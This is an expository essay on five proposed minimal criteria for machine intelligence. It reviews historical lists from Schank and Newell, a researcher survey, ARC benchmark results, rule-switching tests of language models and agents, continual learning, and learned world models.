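# Five proposed minimal criteria for intelligence: flexibility, self-awareness, world-modelling, curiosity and goal setting

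## Where the five criteria come from and what a minimal criterion is

Intelligence has no agreed definition, so people who want to know whether a machine is intelligent often use a list of things it should be able to do. Five capacities that recur in this debate are flexibility, self-awareness, world-modelling, curiosity and goal setting. Some researchers treat such capacities as minimal criteria, meaning conditions a system must meet to count as intelligent at all.

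A flexible system copes with tasks and rule changes that neither its training nor its designers prepared it for. A self-aware system has accurate information about its own knowledge, states and behaviour, and uses it; whether it has conscious experience is a separate question. A system models its world when it can predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. A curious system seeks information for its own sake, beyond what its current task rewards. A system sets goals when it chooses what to pursue, from the next step of an assigned task to a goal that nobody assigned.

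A shop-bought chess computer seems to meet some of these criteria and fail others. It can work out which position will follow from each move, so it predicts very well within chess. But its makers chose winning as its goal, and if someone changes how the knight moves, it will keep playing by the old rules until a programmer updates it. The Yale computer scientists Schank and Owens (1987) complained in *Ten Problems in Artificial Intelligence* that such machines do not remember their games or study their failures. They thought the engineering had succeeded, but that nobody would call the result intelligent in any general sense.

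No known publication proposes exactly these five criteria. The list combines overlapping proposals, and the closest recent one is *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), whose constraints on general intelligence include a persistent model of the world, curiosity and a self-model. The ARC-AGI-3 test is instead based on four components, and Google DeepMind's framework on ten faculties. This variety is unsurprising given that researchers agree little on how to characterize intelligence, even within a single discipline, as Coelho Mollo (2022) observes in *Intelligent Behaviour*.

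### Schank's features and Newell's criteria

The closest older list is Roger Schank's. His essay "What Is AI, Anyway?" appeared in the winter issue of the magazine of AAAI, the American association of AI researchers (AAAI, 1987). In it, Schank named five features of intelligence: communication, internal knowledge, world knowledge, intentionality and creativity. He and Owens had explained the same five in their Yale report at the start of that year.

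Schank and Owens used "internal knowledge" to mean, roughly, knowing what one knows. For example, an intelligent person who knows that solving a problem depends on a fact they lack and cannot reasonably get will not bother to work out half the answer. Schank and Owens saw no way to assess this knowledge except by asking questions and watching behaviour, and they thought the programs of their day did not show it convincingly. They used "world knowledge" to mean awareness of the outside world together with a memory that interprets new experiences in terms of old ones, which is closer to learning than to prediction.

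Schank and Owens used "intentionality" to mean goal-driven behaviour, which differs from the philosophical sense of the word. They judged it by how appropriately and flexibly a system applies its plans to novel situations, rather than by how many plans it has, because a computer can store any number of them. They did not discuss where the goals come from, which is the main difference between their intentionality and goal setting. Creativity, in their account, ranged from an animal finding a new route to food when the old one is blocked to Newton's mechanics. The lower end of that range corresponds to flexibility in the composite list.

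Communication is not one of the five criteria. Schank and Owens already allowed exceptions to it, such as a traveller who seems foolish to everyone he meets because he does not speak the local language. A better reason to leave it out now is that a machine can converse fluently while people still dispute everything else about its intelligence.

In *Designing Information Technology in the Postmodern Age*, Coyne (1995) criticises Schank's list as a product of the rationalism of Descartes and Leibniz, which separates a thinking self from a world of objects and assumes that purposes come before actions. Coyne draws on Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, who argued that people often construct their intentions after the event, and that nobody can separate subjective from objective knowledge without reference to a particular situation. The objection also applies to self-awareness, world-modelling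 and goal setting, which rely on the same divisions. It is weaker against a test of behaviour, because one can check whether a system predicts the result of its own move without settling where the self ends and the world begins.

The other main precursor comes from psychology. Allen Newell, one of the founders of AI, worried that cognitive scientists were studying narrow questions and neglecting the mind as a whole. In 1980 and again in 1990, he listed thirteen functional criteria that an account of the human mind should satisfy. In 2003, the psychologists John Anderson and Christian Lebiere condensed them to twelve, attached a question to each, and called the result the Newell Test. They then graded two theories on a five-step scale from "best" to "worst". One was classical connectionism, which explains thought through simple neural networks. The other was their own theory, ACT-R, which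 combines explicit rules with neural-like quantities. Both theories got "worse" for self-awareness, a criterion Newell had included while admitting that he could not see what function self-awareness served.

The Newell Test grades theories of the human mind, so it does not transfer directly to machines. Its last three criteria concern development in childhood, evolution and realization in the brain, which would exclude any computer. One merit of the test is that it is explicit. *Newell's list* (2004), a commentary on the proposal, contrasts it on this point with the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The commentary also treats a poor result on the Newell Test as a reason to improve the system, which is a gentler use of criteria than declaring the system unintelligent.

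| Composite list | Nearest item in Schank (1987) | Nearest item in Newell (1980, 1990) |
|---|---|---|
| Flexibility | Creativity; plans that carry over to novel situations | Almost arbitrary behaviour as a function of the environment; robustness to error and the unexpected |
| Self-awareness | Internal knowledge | Self-awareness and a sense of self |
| World-modelling | World knowledge | Use of vast knowledge about the environment |
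| Curiosity | None | None; learning from the environment comes nearest |
| Goal setting | Intentionality | Effective adaptive behaviour |
| No counterpart | Communication | Real-time operation, knowledge integration, language, development, evolution, the brain |

Similar words in the table can refer to different ideas. Newell used "flexible behaviour" to mean something close to computational universality, the property that lets a general-purpose computer run any program. People, for example, can learn air-traffic control or programming, although humans did not evolve to do either. A tester who changes the rules of a game halfway through is checking something closer to Newell's separate criterion of robustness to the unexpected.

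Flexibility is the best established of the five in earlier accounts of intelligence. In 1979 Douglas Hofstadter put responding "very flexibly" to situations first in a list of eight essential abilities, which Huotari reproduces in *8 Requirements of Intelligence*. Cogsweb Project's *But What Is Intelligence?* also names flexibility as one of three key features, along with intentionality and "productive laziness", which is roughly the knack of avoiding needless work. Curiosity is the least established. Schank, Newell and Hofstadter all leave it out, and the case for including it rests largely on later work in machine learning.

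### What researchers chose when asked

Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers the question directly in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*. A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns to predict text by training on a very large body of writing. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and reason.

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Starting with this collection, Højer and colleagues drew thirteen criteria from the literature. Their questionnaire gave one-line working definitions for ten of them. Respondents used their own notions of the other three (language understanding, creativity and consciousness), which the main analysis leaves out. The team circulated the questionnaire through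 mailing lists and social media and received 303 complete and 86 partial responses. Many of those who gave up did so after the background questions, and the team suspects that even interested researchers find it hard to specify what they mean by intelligence.

| Criterion offered | Relevant to "intelligence" | Lacking in LLM-based systems |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | 86% | 54% |
| Adaptability | 83% | 55% |
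| Reasoning | 83% | 59% |
| Knowledge acquisition | 79% | 44% |
| Problem solving | 74% | 32% |
| Planning | 70% | 58% |
| Perception | 63% | 47% |
| Language understanding | 57% | 36% |
| Creativity | 56% | 50% |
| Goal achievement | 55% | 32% |
| Interaction with environment | 45% | 43% |
| Consciousness | 35% | 63% |
| Embodiment | 23% | 53% |

The choices varied little with field, occupation or career stage. Generalization meant handling new types of data and situations, and adaptability meant making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. Respondents who picked one tended to pick the other, with a correlation of 0.451, the highest of any pair. Together, the two options cover most of what flexibility means, so flexibility has broad support among researchers.

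The survey is much weaker evidence for the other four criteria, because the questionnaire did not offer them. Goal achievement, chosen by 55%, meant accomplishing "defined objectives", which a system can do without choosing any objective itself. Among the options offered, planning overlaps with world-modelling, since its definition included anticipating future events. Knowledge acquisition overlaps only partly with curiosity, because a bored student can acquire knowledge too. Self-awareness came up only in free comments, from some of the 35 people who described extra criteria. The 35% who chose consciousness each used their own definition of it. A low share for any of the four criteria would have counted against it, but the survey did not measure those shares.

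Only 29% of respondents agreed that current LLM-based systems were intelligent. About 56% of students and 48% of postdocs agreed, while about 77% of senior researchers disagreed. Respondents also chose which entities on a list they considered intelligent, and LLM chatbots ranked between ants and amoebas. Agents built on LLMs ranked slightly lower than plain chatbots. An agent is a system that observes an environment and acts on it over many steps, which a chatbot answering one question barely does. A clear example is a program that reads an error message, edits the code and runs it again.

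These answers date from November 2024 to January 2025, so the 29% is a judgment on the systems available then and is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The shares for what intelligence requires should stay relevant for longer because they concern the concept rather than particular products. However, the sample leans towards Western academics who were interested enough in the subject to volunteer.

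### Thresholds and degrees

A condition is necessary for intelligence if nothing can be intelligent without meeting it. A set of conditions is sufficient if anything that meets them all is intelligent. Petrol is necessary for a petrol car to run, but it is not sufficient, because a car with a full tank won't start if its battery is flat. A minimal criterion is a necessary condition, so if flexibility is one, a system must be flexible to be intelligent but could be flexible without being intelligent.

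One intelligent being without curiosity would show that curiosity is not necessary for intelligence. To show that a set of conditions is not sufficient, we need an example of something plainly unintelligent that meets them all. *What is Intelligence?*, from the Canadian AI institute Amii, gives one. If a goal, stored information and the ability to generalize to new examples were enough for intelligence, a simple regression model, essentially a line fitted through data points, would qualify. Its goal is to reduce error, its weights store information from the data, and it can make predictions for new points.

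Schank and Owens are inconsistent about whether their five features are necessary for intelligence. In their abstract, they present the features as essential aspects that every human, animal or intelligent machine must show to some degree, but in the body of the report they write that a being could lack any one of them and still count as intelligent. The second position is more careful, and it makes the features typical signs of intelligence rather than minimal criteria. Legg and Hutter's collection includes a genuine minimal criterion from the psychologist James Drever, who wrote in 1952 that intelligence "in its lowest terms" is present where an animal or person is aware, however dimly, that its behaviour is relevant to an objective. This criterion combines a little self-awareness with having a goal.

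Most AI researchers in the same collection measure intelligence by degree. Legg and Hutter found three common features across the definitions: an agent interacts with an environment, it can succeed or fail at some goal, and it adapts to different goals and environments. Their own definition makes intelligence a measure of how well an agent achieves goals across a wide range of environments. On this scale, a thermostat would get a very low score rather than fail. The definition doesn't list learning and understanding separately, because Legg and Hutter regard them as implicit in success. One could treat curiosity and self-knowledge the same way, counting them only so far as they raise the score. This approach is probably the most serious rival to any list of minimal criteria.

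A property that comes in degrees can still have a threshold, as body temperature does for fever. Temple University's course notes *Artificial General Intelligence* describe intelligence as a matter of degree, with a boundary that should be neither too wide nor too narrow. They count a system as unintelligent because its responses are fixed, not merely because it lacks ability. Several respondents to the survey by Højer and colleagues rejected any such boundary. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) also treats flexibility as one axis of a space with several dimensions, and autonomy as another graded axis. A system could then be high on one axis and low on the other, which a single yes or no would hide.

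One argument for fixing a threshold in advance is that people have moved it before. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* recounts how people stopped treating chess as a proxy for thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and how GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025 with little public notice. Money can also depend on whether a threshold has been met. Under a contract revised in October 2025, a panel of experts must verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached artificial general intelligence, and some of Microsoft's rights depend on the result. Still, people don't always move a threshold in bad faith. Schank and Owens thought chess had disappointed people because people had never been clear about what they expected of a chess-playing machine. Writing criteria down at least makes people state their expectations before the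 result is in.

### What a test result belongs to

A system's capability is what it can do when asked, and its propensity is what it tends to do unasked. Flexibility and world-modelling are mostly capabilities, so a tester can set a task and score the result. Curiosity is a propensity by definition. If a tester tells a model to explore and it explores, the tester learns that it can follow the instruction, but not whether it would explore unasked. Goal setting raises a similar difficulty because a request to choose a goal is itself an assigned task.

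Some psychologists have wanted to exclude propensities from intelligence. Cyril Burt, in a 1957 passage that Legg and Hutter quote, held that a fair measure should exclude the effects of a child's zeal, interest and industry. Anyone who makes curiosity a criterion must either reject that view or argue that a mind with no interest in anything would never learn much that it could use intelligently.

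How a system acquired its behaviour also matters. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned higher rewards. Because designers usually choose the reward, a system that persistently pursues a goal may still be pursuing its designers' goal. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* therefore calls for methods to establish whether a system generates its own goals or inherits them.

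Language models are usually tested inside a harness, the software that supplies their memory, tools and instructions. A model may cope with a long game only because its harness records every past move. An engineer may be happy to credit the model and harness together. *What General Intelligence Requires* is stricter about world models. It requires a system to revise its own learned representation as evidence arrives, so a retrieval store attached to a network with fixed weights does not qualify. Testers who report a pass should therefore name the harness as well as the model.

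Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the capacity it is named after. The psychologist Edwin Boring avoided the issue by defining intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, but anyone who names a capacity before building the test has to address it. A model may score well because it saw the test questions during training or because it exploits a shortcut in the wording. Højer and colleagues note that the field has no solid method for ensuring validity when the target is as loosely defined as reasoning, and 62% of their respondents believed that no adequate test of intelligence exists. Tests of generalization had the most support of the options offered, at 37%. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses the continuing search for better methods in her interview in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026).

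Self-awareness can be hard to test because a language model was trained on many first-person descriptions of thinking and can produce another whether or not it is true of the model. *What General Intelligence Requires* concludes that behaviour alone cannot establish whether a persistent self-representation underlies such descriptions. Coelho Mollo defends a behavioural characterization of intelligence, under which a tester can call a system intelligent without examining what produces its behaviour. The definition of self-awareness used here falls between these positions. It requires a system to have accurate information about itself, which a tester can check by comparing a model's predictions about its own answers with the answers it then gives.

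## Flexibility: coping with new tasks and changed rules

People use the word flexibility for at least three abilities. A new waiter who works out how to use an unfamiliar till has generalized to a new task. If the till later stops sending orders to the kitchen, and he notices and switches to paper slips, he has coped with a changed rule. If he is better at the job six months later and still remembers how the till works, he has continued to learn. A machine can have one of these abilities without the others, so researchers mostly test them separately.

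### Intelligence as efficient learning

The best-known account of task generalization comes from the AI researcher François Chollet. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it. They can build knowledge of a task into a system, or train it on unlimited examples, until it performs well at that task and at nothing else. Chollet proposed to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a single task, his formula simplifies to:

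intelligence = skill × generalization difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

The full version weights each task by how much we value it and averages over a chosen range of tasks.

Chollet defines priors and experience in terms of the shortest computer program that performs the task well enough. Priors are the share of this program that the system's starting state supplies. Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives during training, measured on the same scale. Repeated information therefore doesn't count against a system that learned it the first time.

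Generalization difficulty is the share of the program that a system can get neither from its starting state nor from the simplest rule that fits its training examples. (Chollet's wording describes the share that training explains, but his formula gives the share that it leaves unexplained.) He illustrates the idea with points on a line. A system learns that the point at −0.75 is labelled "false" and the point at 0.15 is labelled "true". A very simple rule, that everything above zero is true, fits both points but fails when a point at −0.1 also turns out to be true. A longer program that stored both points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right. If the simplest rule had worked on every new case, the generalization difficulty would have been zero, and so would the system's score, however skilful it was.

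Suppose two systems learn the same card game from the same lessons, and both end with a skill of 0.9. The game has a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both systems start with priors of 0.2. The fast learner needs ten lessons, which gives it an experience of 0.3. The slow learner needs a hundred, which gives it an experience of 0.8. The fast learner scores 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.3) = 1.08, and the slow learner scores 0.9 × 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.54. On Chollet's measure, the fast learner is twice as intelligent, even though a card tournament would rank the two equal.

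Nobody can calculate these numbers exactly for a real system, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a given job. The formula is more useful as advice to test designers, who should set tasks that nobody could have prepared for and record what the system knew and practised beforehand.

The formula doesn't set a threshold for intelligence either. Chollet treats general intelligence as a spectrum, always relative to some range of tasks, even in people. For example, people are good at finding a short route through a set of points but much worse at finding the longest one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in dialogue form, accepts that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it captures everything we intuitively mean by the word. A minimal criterion doesn't have to capture everything, because a necessary condition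 can be one part of intelligence among several.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet also published a set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule.

*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) describes a puzzle with two example pairs. The input grids contain red line segments. In the output grids, each segment is the axis of symmetry of a light blue diamond that surrounds it. A solver has to see the red cells as lines rather than unrelated squares, notice the symmetry, and work out without being told how far each diamond should extend from its line. It then has to draw the right diamonds in a new grid. It gets two attempts, and an attempt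 with even one wrong cell earns no credit.

The puzzles require no language or schooling. They rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, which children have from a very early age and which includes ideas about objects, small numbers, simple geometry and the goals of other agents. Chollet restricted the puzzles to this knowledge so that people and machines would start from similar priors. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the format but has harder puzzles, many of which involve several rules applied in sequence or a rule that depends on context.

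Scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed below 20% until 2024, according to Vahdati and colleagues. They then rose quickly as developers gave systems more time to reason about each puzzle, and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had passed 96% by February 2026. On ARC-AGI-2, OpenAI's o3 scored 3%, according to Chollet and colleagues in *ARC-AGI-2* (May 2025). In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8%, according to an ARC Prize Foundation result quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The scores in between come from Vahdati and colleagues and the foundation's report, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), and the latest competition result comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

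| System | Date | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | May 2025 | 3% | – |
| NVARC (competition winner) | November 2025 | 24% | $0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Late 2025 | 31% | $0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro with a harness by the company Poetiq | Late 2025 | 54% | $31 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | By February 2026 | 84.6% | $13.62 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 95.8% | – |
| Yi-Chia Chen's system (competition winner) | December 2026 | 91.25% | – |

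The competition entries ran offline on limited hardware and were tested on puzzles the organizers had never shared. Commercial models are usually tested on a different set, which their developers' servers have already processed, so the two kinds of score are not strictly comparable.

Tables often give the human score on ARC-AGI-2 as 100% because at least two people solved each puzzle, which can mislead readers comparing AI systems with people. Vahdati and colleagues report that the average test-taker solved 60% of the puzzles, and that an average online worker solved 77% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1. The best systems of late 2026 are therefore well ahead of a typical person on this kind of puzzle.

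### When the rules change

Psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since the 1940s to study how people cope when a rule changes partway through a task, which doesn't happen within an ARC puzzle. A player sees four cards that differ in the shape, colour and number of their symbols, and has to match each new card to one of the four. The tester doesn't reveal which feature to match, says only "right" or "wrong", and changes the rule without warning after a run of right answers. A player who has been matching by colour and continues to do so after the rule changes makes a perseverative error. The test is sensitive to damage to the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that helps to control behaviour.

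Early chatbots coped badly with changed rules. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that ChatGPT-3.5 Turbo was 25.1% accurate after the rule secretly switched from colour to shape, about the same as guessing among four cards.

The same model can pass or fail the test depending on whether it can reason step by step before answering. *Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) compared 30 people with three models released in 2024: GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On a scale where the people averaged 0.95, the models scored 0.10 or less when they had to answer immediately. They scored between 0.92 and 1.00 when they could reason about written descriptions of the cards. Claude did almost as well with pictures, while GPT-4o and Gemini completed only about half the rules they could have.

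The card test is famous, so descriptions of it might have been in the models' training data. To check whether this explained the results, Hao and colleagues disguised the test as a classification of alien planetary systems, with orbits, atmospheres and moons in place of shapes, colours and numbers. The results followed the same pattern. This makes it unlikely that the models had memorized particular cards, but the disguised test keeps the original's logical structure, and earlier exposure to that structure could still have helped.

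*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) tested ten newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, against 11 people. Its harder version of the test added background colour as a fourth possible rule. With written descriptions, the strongest models matched or beat the people. The weaker models had trouble with pictures and made most of their errors after finding the right rule, when they drifted away from it or returned to a rule that the feedback had already excluded. Flexibility also requires keeping a rule that works, since a system that switched rules at random would never appear stuck but would not be flexible.

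Models that do well at card sorting may not do well at other kinds of switching. Haznitrama and colleagues compared models' card-sorting scores with their scores on a test that requires changing tasks during a conversation, and found a correlation of only 0.24. With only ten models, that figure is compatible with no relationship or a fairly strong one, so it does not establish that the tests measure the same thing.

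Researchers can also study switching by measuring how much evidence a system needs before it switches. In a reversal task, the correct responses to several stimuli all change together. Someone who understands this can correct all their responses after a mistake on just one stimulus. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) reports that people and LLMs both recovered after one error in sessions that showed inference. But the researchers selected those sessions for high accuracy immediately after the first error, so the rapid recovery is partly a result of the selection.

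In all these tests the possible answers are few and the player knows them. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes a more open test, in which an agent has to find out which objects switch on a machine. At first the machine needs two particular objects together. After the agent has succeeded several times, the rule changes without warning so that, for example, a different object is enough by itself. The agent had no reason to expect that rules could change, and has to discover both the new object and the new kind of rule.

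Work is often like this too. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents 90 turns of scheduling requests and three groups of tools that could do the same job. Only one group worked at a time, and the working group changed without notice up to three times. Ye measured the share of the agent's calls that went to the working group after each change, then multiplied the shares together. An agent that sends half its calls to the working group after each of two changes scores 0.25.

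GPT-5.5 averaged only 0.14, but it still completed between 69% and 100% of its tasks, depending on the sequence of changes, because it usually called the working tools along with the broken ones. This is wasteful, but it's a sensible precaution when it's unclear which tool will fail next. A more serious problem was that Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a smaller model, kept going back to broken tools when the only working ones had never worked before. In those cases it completed as few as 23% of its tasks.

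Ye then added an instruction to reuse a tool that had just worked and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose to 0.86, and DeepSeek V4 Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74. Flash-Lite and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5 barely improved. The two stronger models evidently could switch cleanly but tended not to without the instruction. In a deployed agent, that tendency matters more than the ability, because nobody will be there to tell it that a tool has stopped working.

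### Learning after deployment

A language model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they store what it has learned. Developers normally freeze them before releasing the model. The model can still use whatever is in its context window, the text it can process at one time, so it can pick up the rules of a new game from a few paragraphs. But the conversation doesn't change the weights, so the model starts the next one without what it picked up, unless the new context includes saved notes.

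Developers could keep training the model on what it encounters, but new training can overwrite old skills, a problem researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Networks that train on one task after another can also become worse at learning anything new. Dohare and colleagues described this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024, and Ye likens it to an agent's attachment to tools that no longer work.

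Most agents therefore rely on notes. The standard harness in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lets a model carry forward the notes it chooses to keep. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a more elaborate system. In an unfamiliar game, the agent tries a few actions to test a guess about the rules, then records confirmed rules, excluded guesses and any scripts worth reusing. These files survive when the context window fills up, so the agent can continue from where it was. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC-AGI-3, the interactive successor to the grid puzzles, without training its weights on the test games.

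An agent that keeps notes has to decide what to write before it knows what will be useful, and it has to find and read the right note later. Some skills, such as riding a bicycle, are also hard to write down.

Under Chollet's definition, a model with frozen weights can still be intelligent if it can produce new skills for new tasks. He calls a trained network that can only play one game a skill program, the product of intelligence rather than an intelligent system. But he considers an engine intelligent if it looks at an ARC puzzle and writes a program to solve it. Frieder's agents write and test such programs for ARC-AGI-2, where they scored 87.22 on the public leaderboard.

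Other systems do change their weights during the test. The winners of the 2025 competition trained their network further on the examples in each new puzzle. CompressARC, a much smaller system that Chollet and colleagues describe, starts with 76,000 random weights and trains on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes before answering. It solved 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. It starts again from random weights for each puzzle, so it doesn't accumulate knowledge.

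These systems learn during tests that last minutes or hours. Full continual learning would mean that a system does better in June because of what it did in January. One could test for this by comparing an experienced copy of the system with a fresh copy on new tasks, then checking that the experienced copy had kept its old skills. The ARC competitions do not include this comparison, so even a perfect score would be little evidence of learning over months.

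### Whether training did the work

Critics object that high scores come from dense training on similar tasks, a concern even when no test answers have leaked. Similarly, a student who has practised ten thousand past papers may do well on an exam with new questions and still be lost when the syllabus changes.

Chollet and colleagues found evidence for this worry in their own tests. Language models receive an ARC grid as rows of numbers, each standing for a colour. The foundation's prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours, yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning about a puzzle used the correct ARC colours for 3 (green) and 6 (magenta). Chollet and colleagues concluded that ARC data must be well represented in the model's training. They could not tell whether Google had included the data deliberately or how much it had raised the score. They also credited such systems with "non-zero fluid intelligence",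 meaning some ability to solve problems they have not learned to solve.

Competition entries rely on practice too. Vahdati and colleagues note that the 2025 winners needed to practise on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles to reach 24%. In Chollet's formula, this practice adds to experience and so lowers the measured intelligence, even though it raises the puzzle score.

Melanie Mitchell has drawn attention to shortcuts, where a system gets the right answer using a different rule from the one the designer intended. She and her co-authors tested this in *Do AI Models Perform Human-like Abstract Reasoning Across Modalities?* (2025) by asking models to state the rule behind their answers to simple ARC-style puzzles. With text input, the best models often relied on surface features and captured the intended idea less often than people did. For instance, a model might use the fact that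 red has a higher code number than blue, which means nothing to someone looking at the picture. In earlier work cited by Haznitrama and colleagues, Martha Lewis and Mitchell found that language models failed at simple letter patterns when the alphabet was in an unusual order.

One reply is that shortcuts are less useful here than in most tests. Each hidden puzzle has its own rule, so a system that solves nine in ten must find a new shortcut almost every time, which is also a kind of adaptation. The rule in a model's explanation may also differ from the process that produced its answer. Neither point removes the worry, since a shortcut that happens to work on one grid may fail on the next.

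Experiments with small networks are a better reply, because their makers know exactly what the networks have seen. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained a small network from scratch in an hour and a half, using only ARC puzzles. It scored 44% on the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation but only 7% on ARC-AGI-2. In December 2026, Faisal reported that another network trained from scratch, with 76 million weights, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. Neither network could have absorbed the answers from the internet. They are good evidence that a machine can learn from little experience but poor evidence of broad flexibility, because they solve only ARC puzzles.

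The drop in scores between versions of the test is also relevant to the objection. Vahdati and colleagues found that all kinds of system scored two to three times lower on ARC-AGI-2 than on ARC-AGI-1, and took this as a sign of fundamental limits in combining rules. In their own figures, however, Gemini 3 Deep Think fell only from 96% to 84.6%, and GPT-6.2 Astra's score of 95.8% makes such a limit unlikely. But developers had more than a year to practise on the new puzzles, so the recovery could reflect better preparation rather than greater flexibility.

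Some recent results cannot come from leaked answers. Faisal mentions Levent Alpöge's proof, produced with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. No training set could have contained that proof. But models are trained extensively in mathematics, and a proof checker can detect their errors. Chollet and colleagues had already named ample knowledge and checkable feedback as the two conditions under which current systems work reliably. The proof is strong evidence that systems can go beyond their training within a well-covered subject, but weaker evidence that they can do so in subjects they have barely been trained on.

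### What would count as a pass

A test of task generalization should use hidden tasks in a format that nobody built or trained the system to handle. A minimal criterion could set the threshold well below the average person's score, because a person who solved only a third of the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles would still be flexible. GPT-6.2 Astra and Chen's system are both more accurate than the average person, but Chen entered the system in a competition for exactly these puzzles, which makes it look more like the chess computer. A general-purpose model has a better claim to flexibility, because the same model can also write software or prove theorems.

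It is much less clear how efficiently these models learned, since outsiders don't know how many similar puzzles they trained on. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task as a measure of efficiency. This discourages brute force, but the cost of running a model doesn't measure how much experience it was trained on.

To pass on rule switching, a system should notice an unannounced change from feedback alone, drop the old rule after a few errors and stick to the new one. The strongest models do this in card sorting when they can reason in text. In Ye's test, GPT-5.5 usually found the working tools but was slow to give up the broken ones. That is enough for a minimal pass, though the extra calls to broken tools could be a problem for users who pay for each call.

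Current systems are weakest at continual learning. A frozen model fails at it on its own, but an agent with files can succeed for the duration of a test if we count the files as part of the system. Flexibility should not require continual learning, however, because some people with severe amnesia cannot form lasting memories of new events but can still solve unfamiliar problems, and nobody concludes that they are not intelligent.

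## World-modelling: predicting what will follow

The waiter who noticed that his till had stopped sending orders was expecting food to come out of the kitchen. AI researchers call the source of such expectations a world model, but they use the term loosely. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the term can refer to a model of how an environment changes, a video generator, a learned simulator, or a system that predicts observations and actions together.

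The most precise definition comes from reinforcement learning. A state describes how things stand at one moment. A transition function gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and an action:

P(next state | present state, action)

In this sense, a system has a world model if it has learned a good approximation of that function for its environment. The approximation can leave things out. For example, a driver can predict what the brakes will do without knowing how the radio works.

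### Predictions and good moves

A hypothetical robot stands on a three-by-three grid of tiles with a charger in the top right corner. The floor is slippery, so each move works 80% of the time and otherwise leaves the robot where it was.

A programmer can give the robot a table of good moves, with one row per tile. The row for the bottom left tile might be "go up". Engineers call such a table a policy. A world model of the same floor needs 36 rows, one for every combination of tile and move. One row would be "from the bottom left tile, going up leads to the middle left tile with probability 0.8 and back to the bottom left tile with probability 0.2".

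A robot reaches the charger equally fast with either table. But if someone moves the charger to the bottom right corner, the robot with the table of good moves still heads for the top right. The robot with the world model can work out which moves lead to the new corner and write a new table of good moves.

### Systems that developers train to predict

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known case for learned world models in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). He pointed out that people and animals learn how things behave largely by watching, before anyone sets them a task. A machine that learned this way could predict the results of different sequences of actions and carry out the one with the best predicted result, whereas a system that learns purely by trial and error has to take an action to find out that it is a mistake.

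LeCun also thought that a machine should not try to predict everything. In a video of a tree on a windy day, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, and a system that tries will waste computation on details that don't matter. He proposed the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, as an alternative. It hides parts of a video and learns to predict a list of numbers that summarises each hidden part, instead of its pixels.

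Meta researchers followed this design in *V-JEPA 2* (2025). They trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video, then on about 62 hours of robot-arm video, from which it learned to predict the effects of an arm's movements. To plan, the system predicts the results of many possible movements, and the robot makes the one whose result comes closest to a goal people supply. The system could grasp and move objects in places it had never seen, without training on those tasks. It is less good at predicting what people will do. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it scored 39.7% on a test of predicting a person's next action in a kitchen video, even with five guesses.

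Google DeepMind's Genie 2 (2024) starts from a single image and generates video of a three-dimensional scene that responds to a keyboard and mouse. It fits the definition of world-modelling closely because it generates each frame from the previous frames and an action. But Genie 2 only simulates, so another agent has to supply the goals and use the predictions. Language models can play a similar role in text, and *GlobeBench* (2026) and *World Agent* (2026) examine how well such models can run an environment for others to act in.

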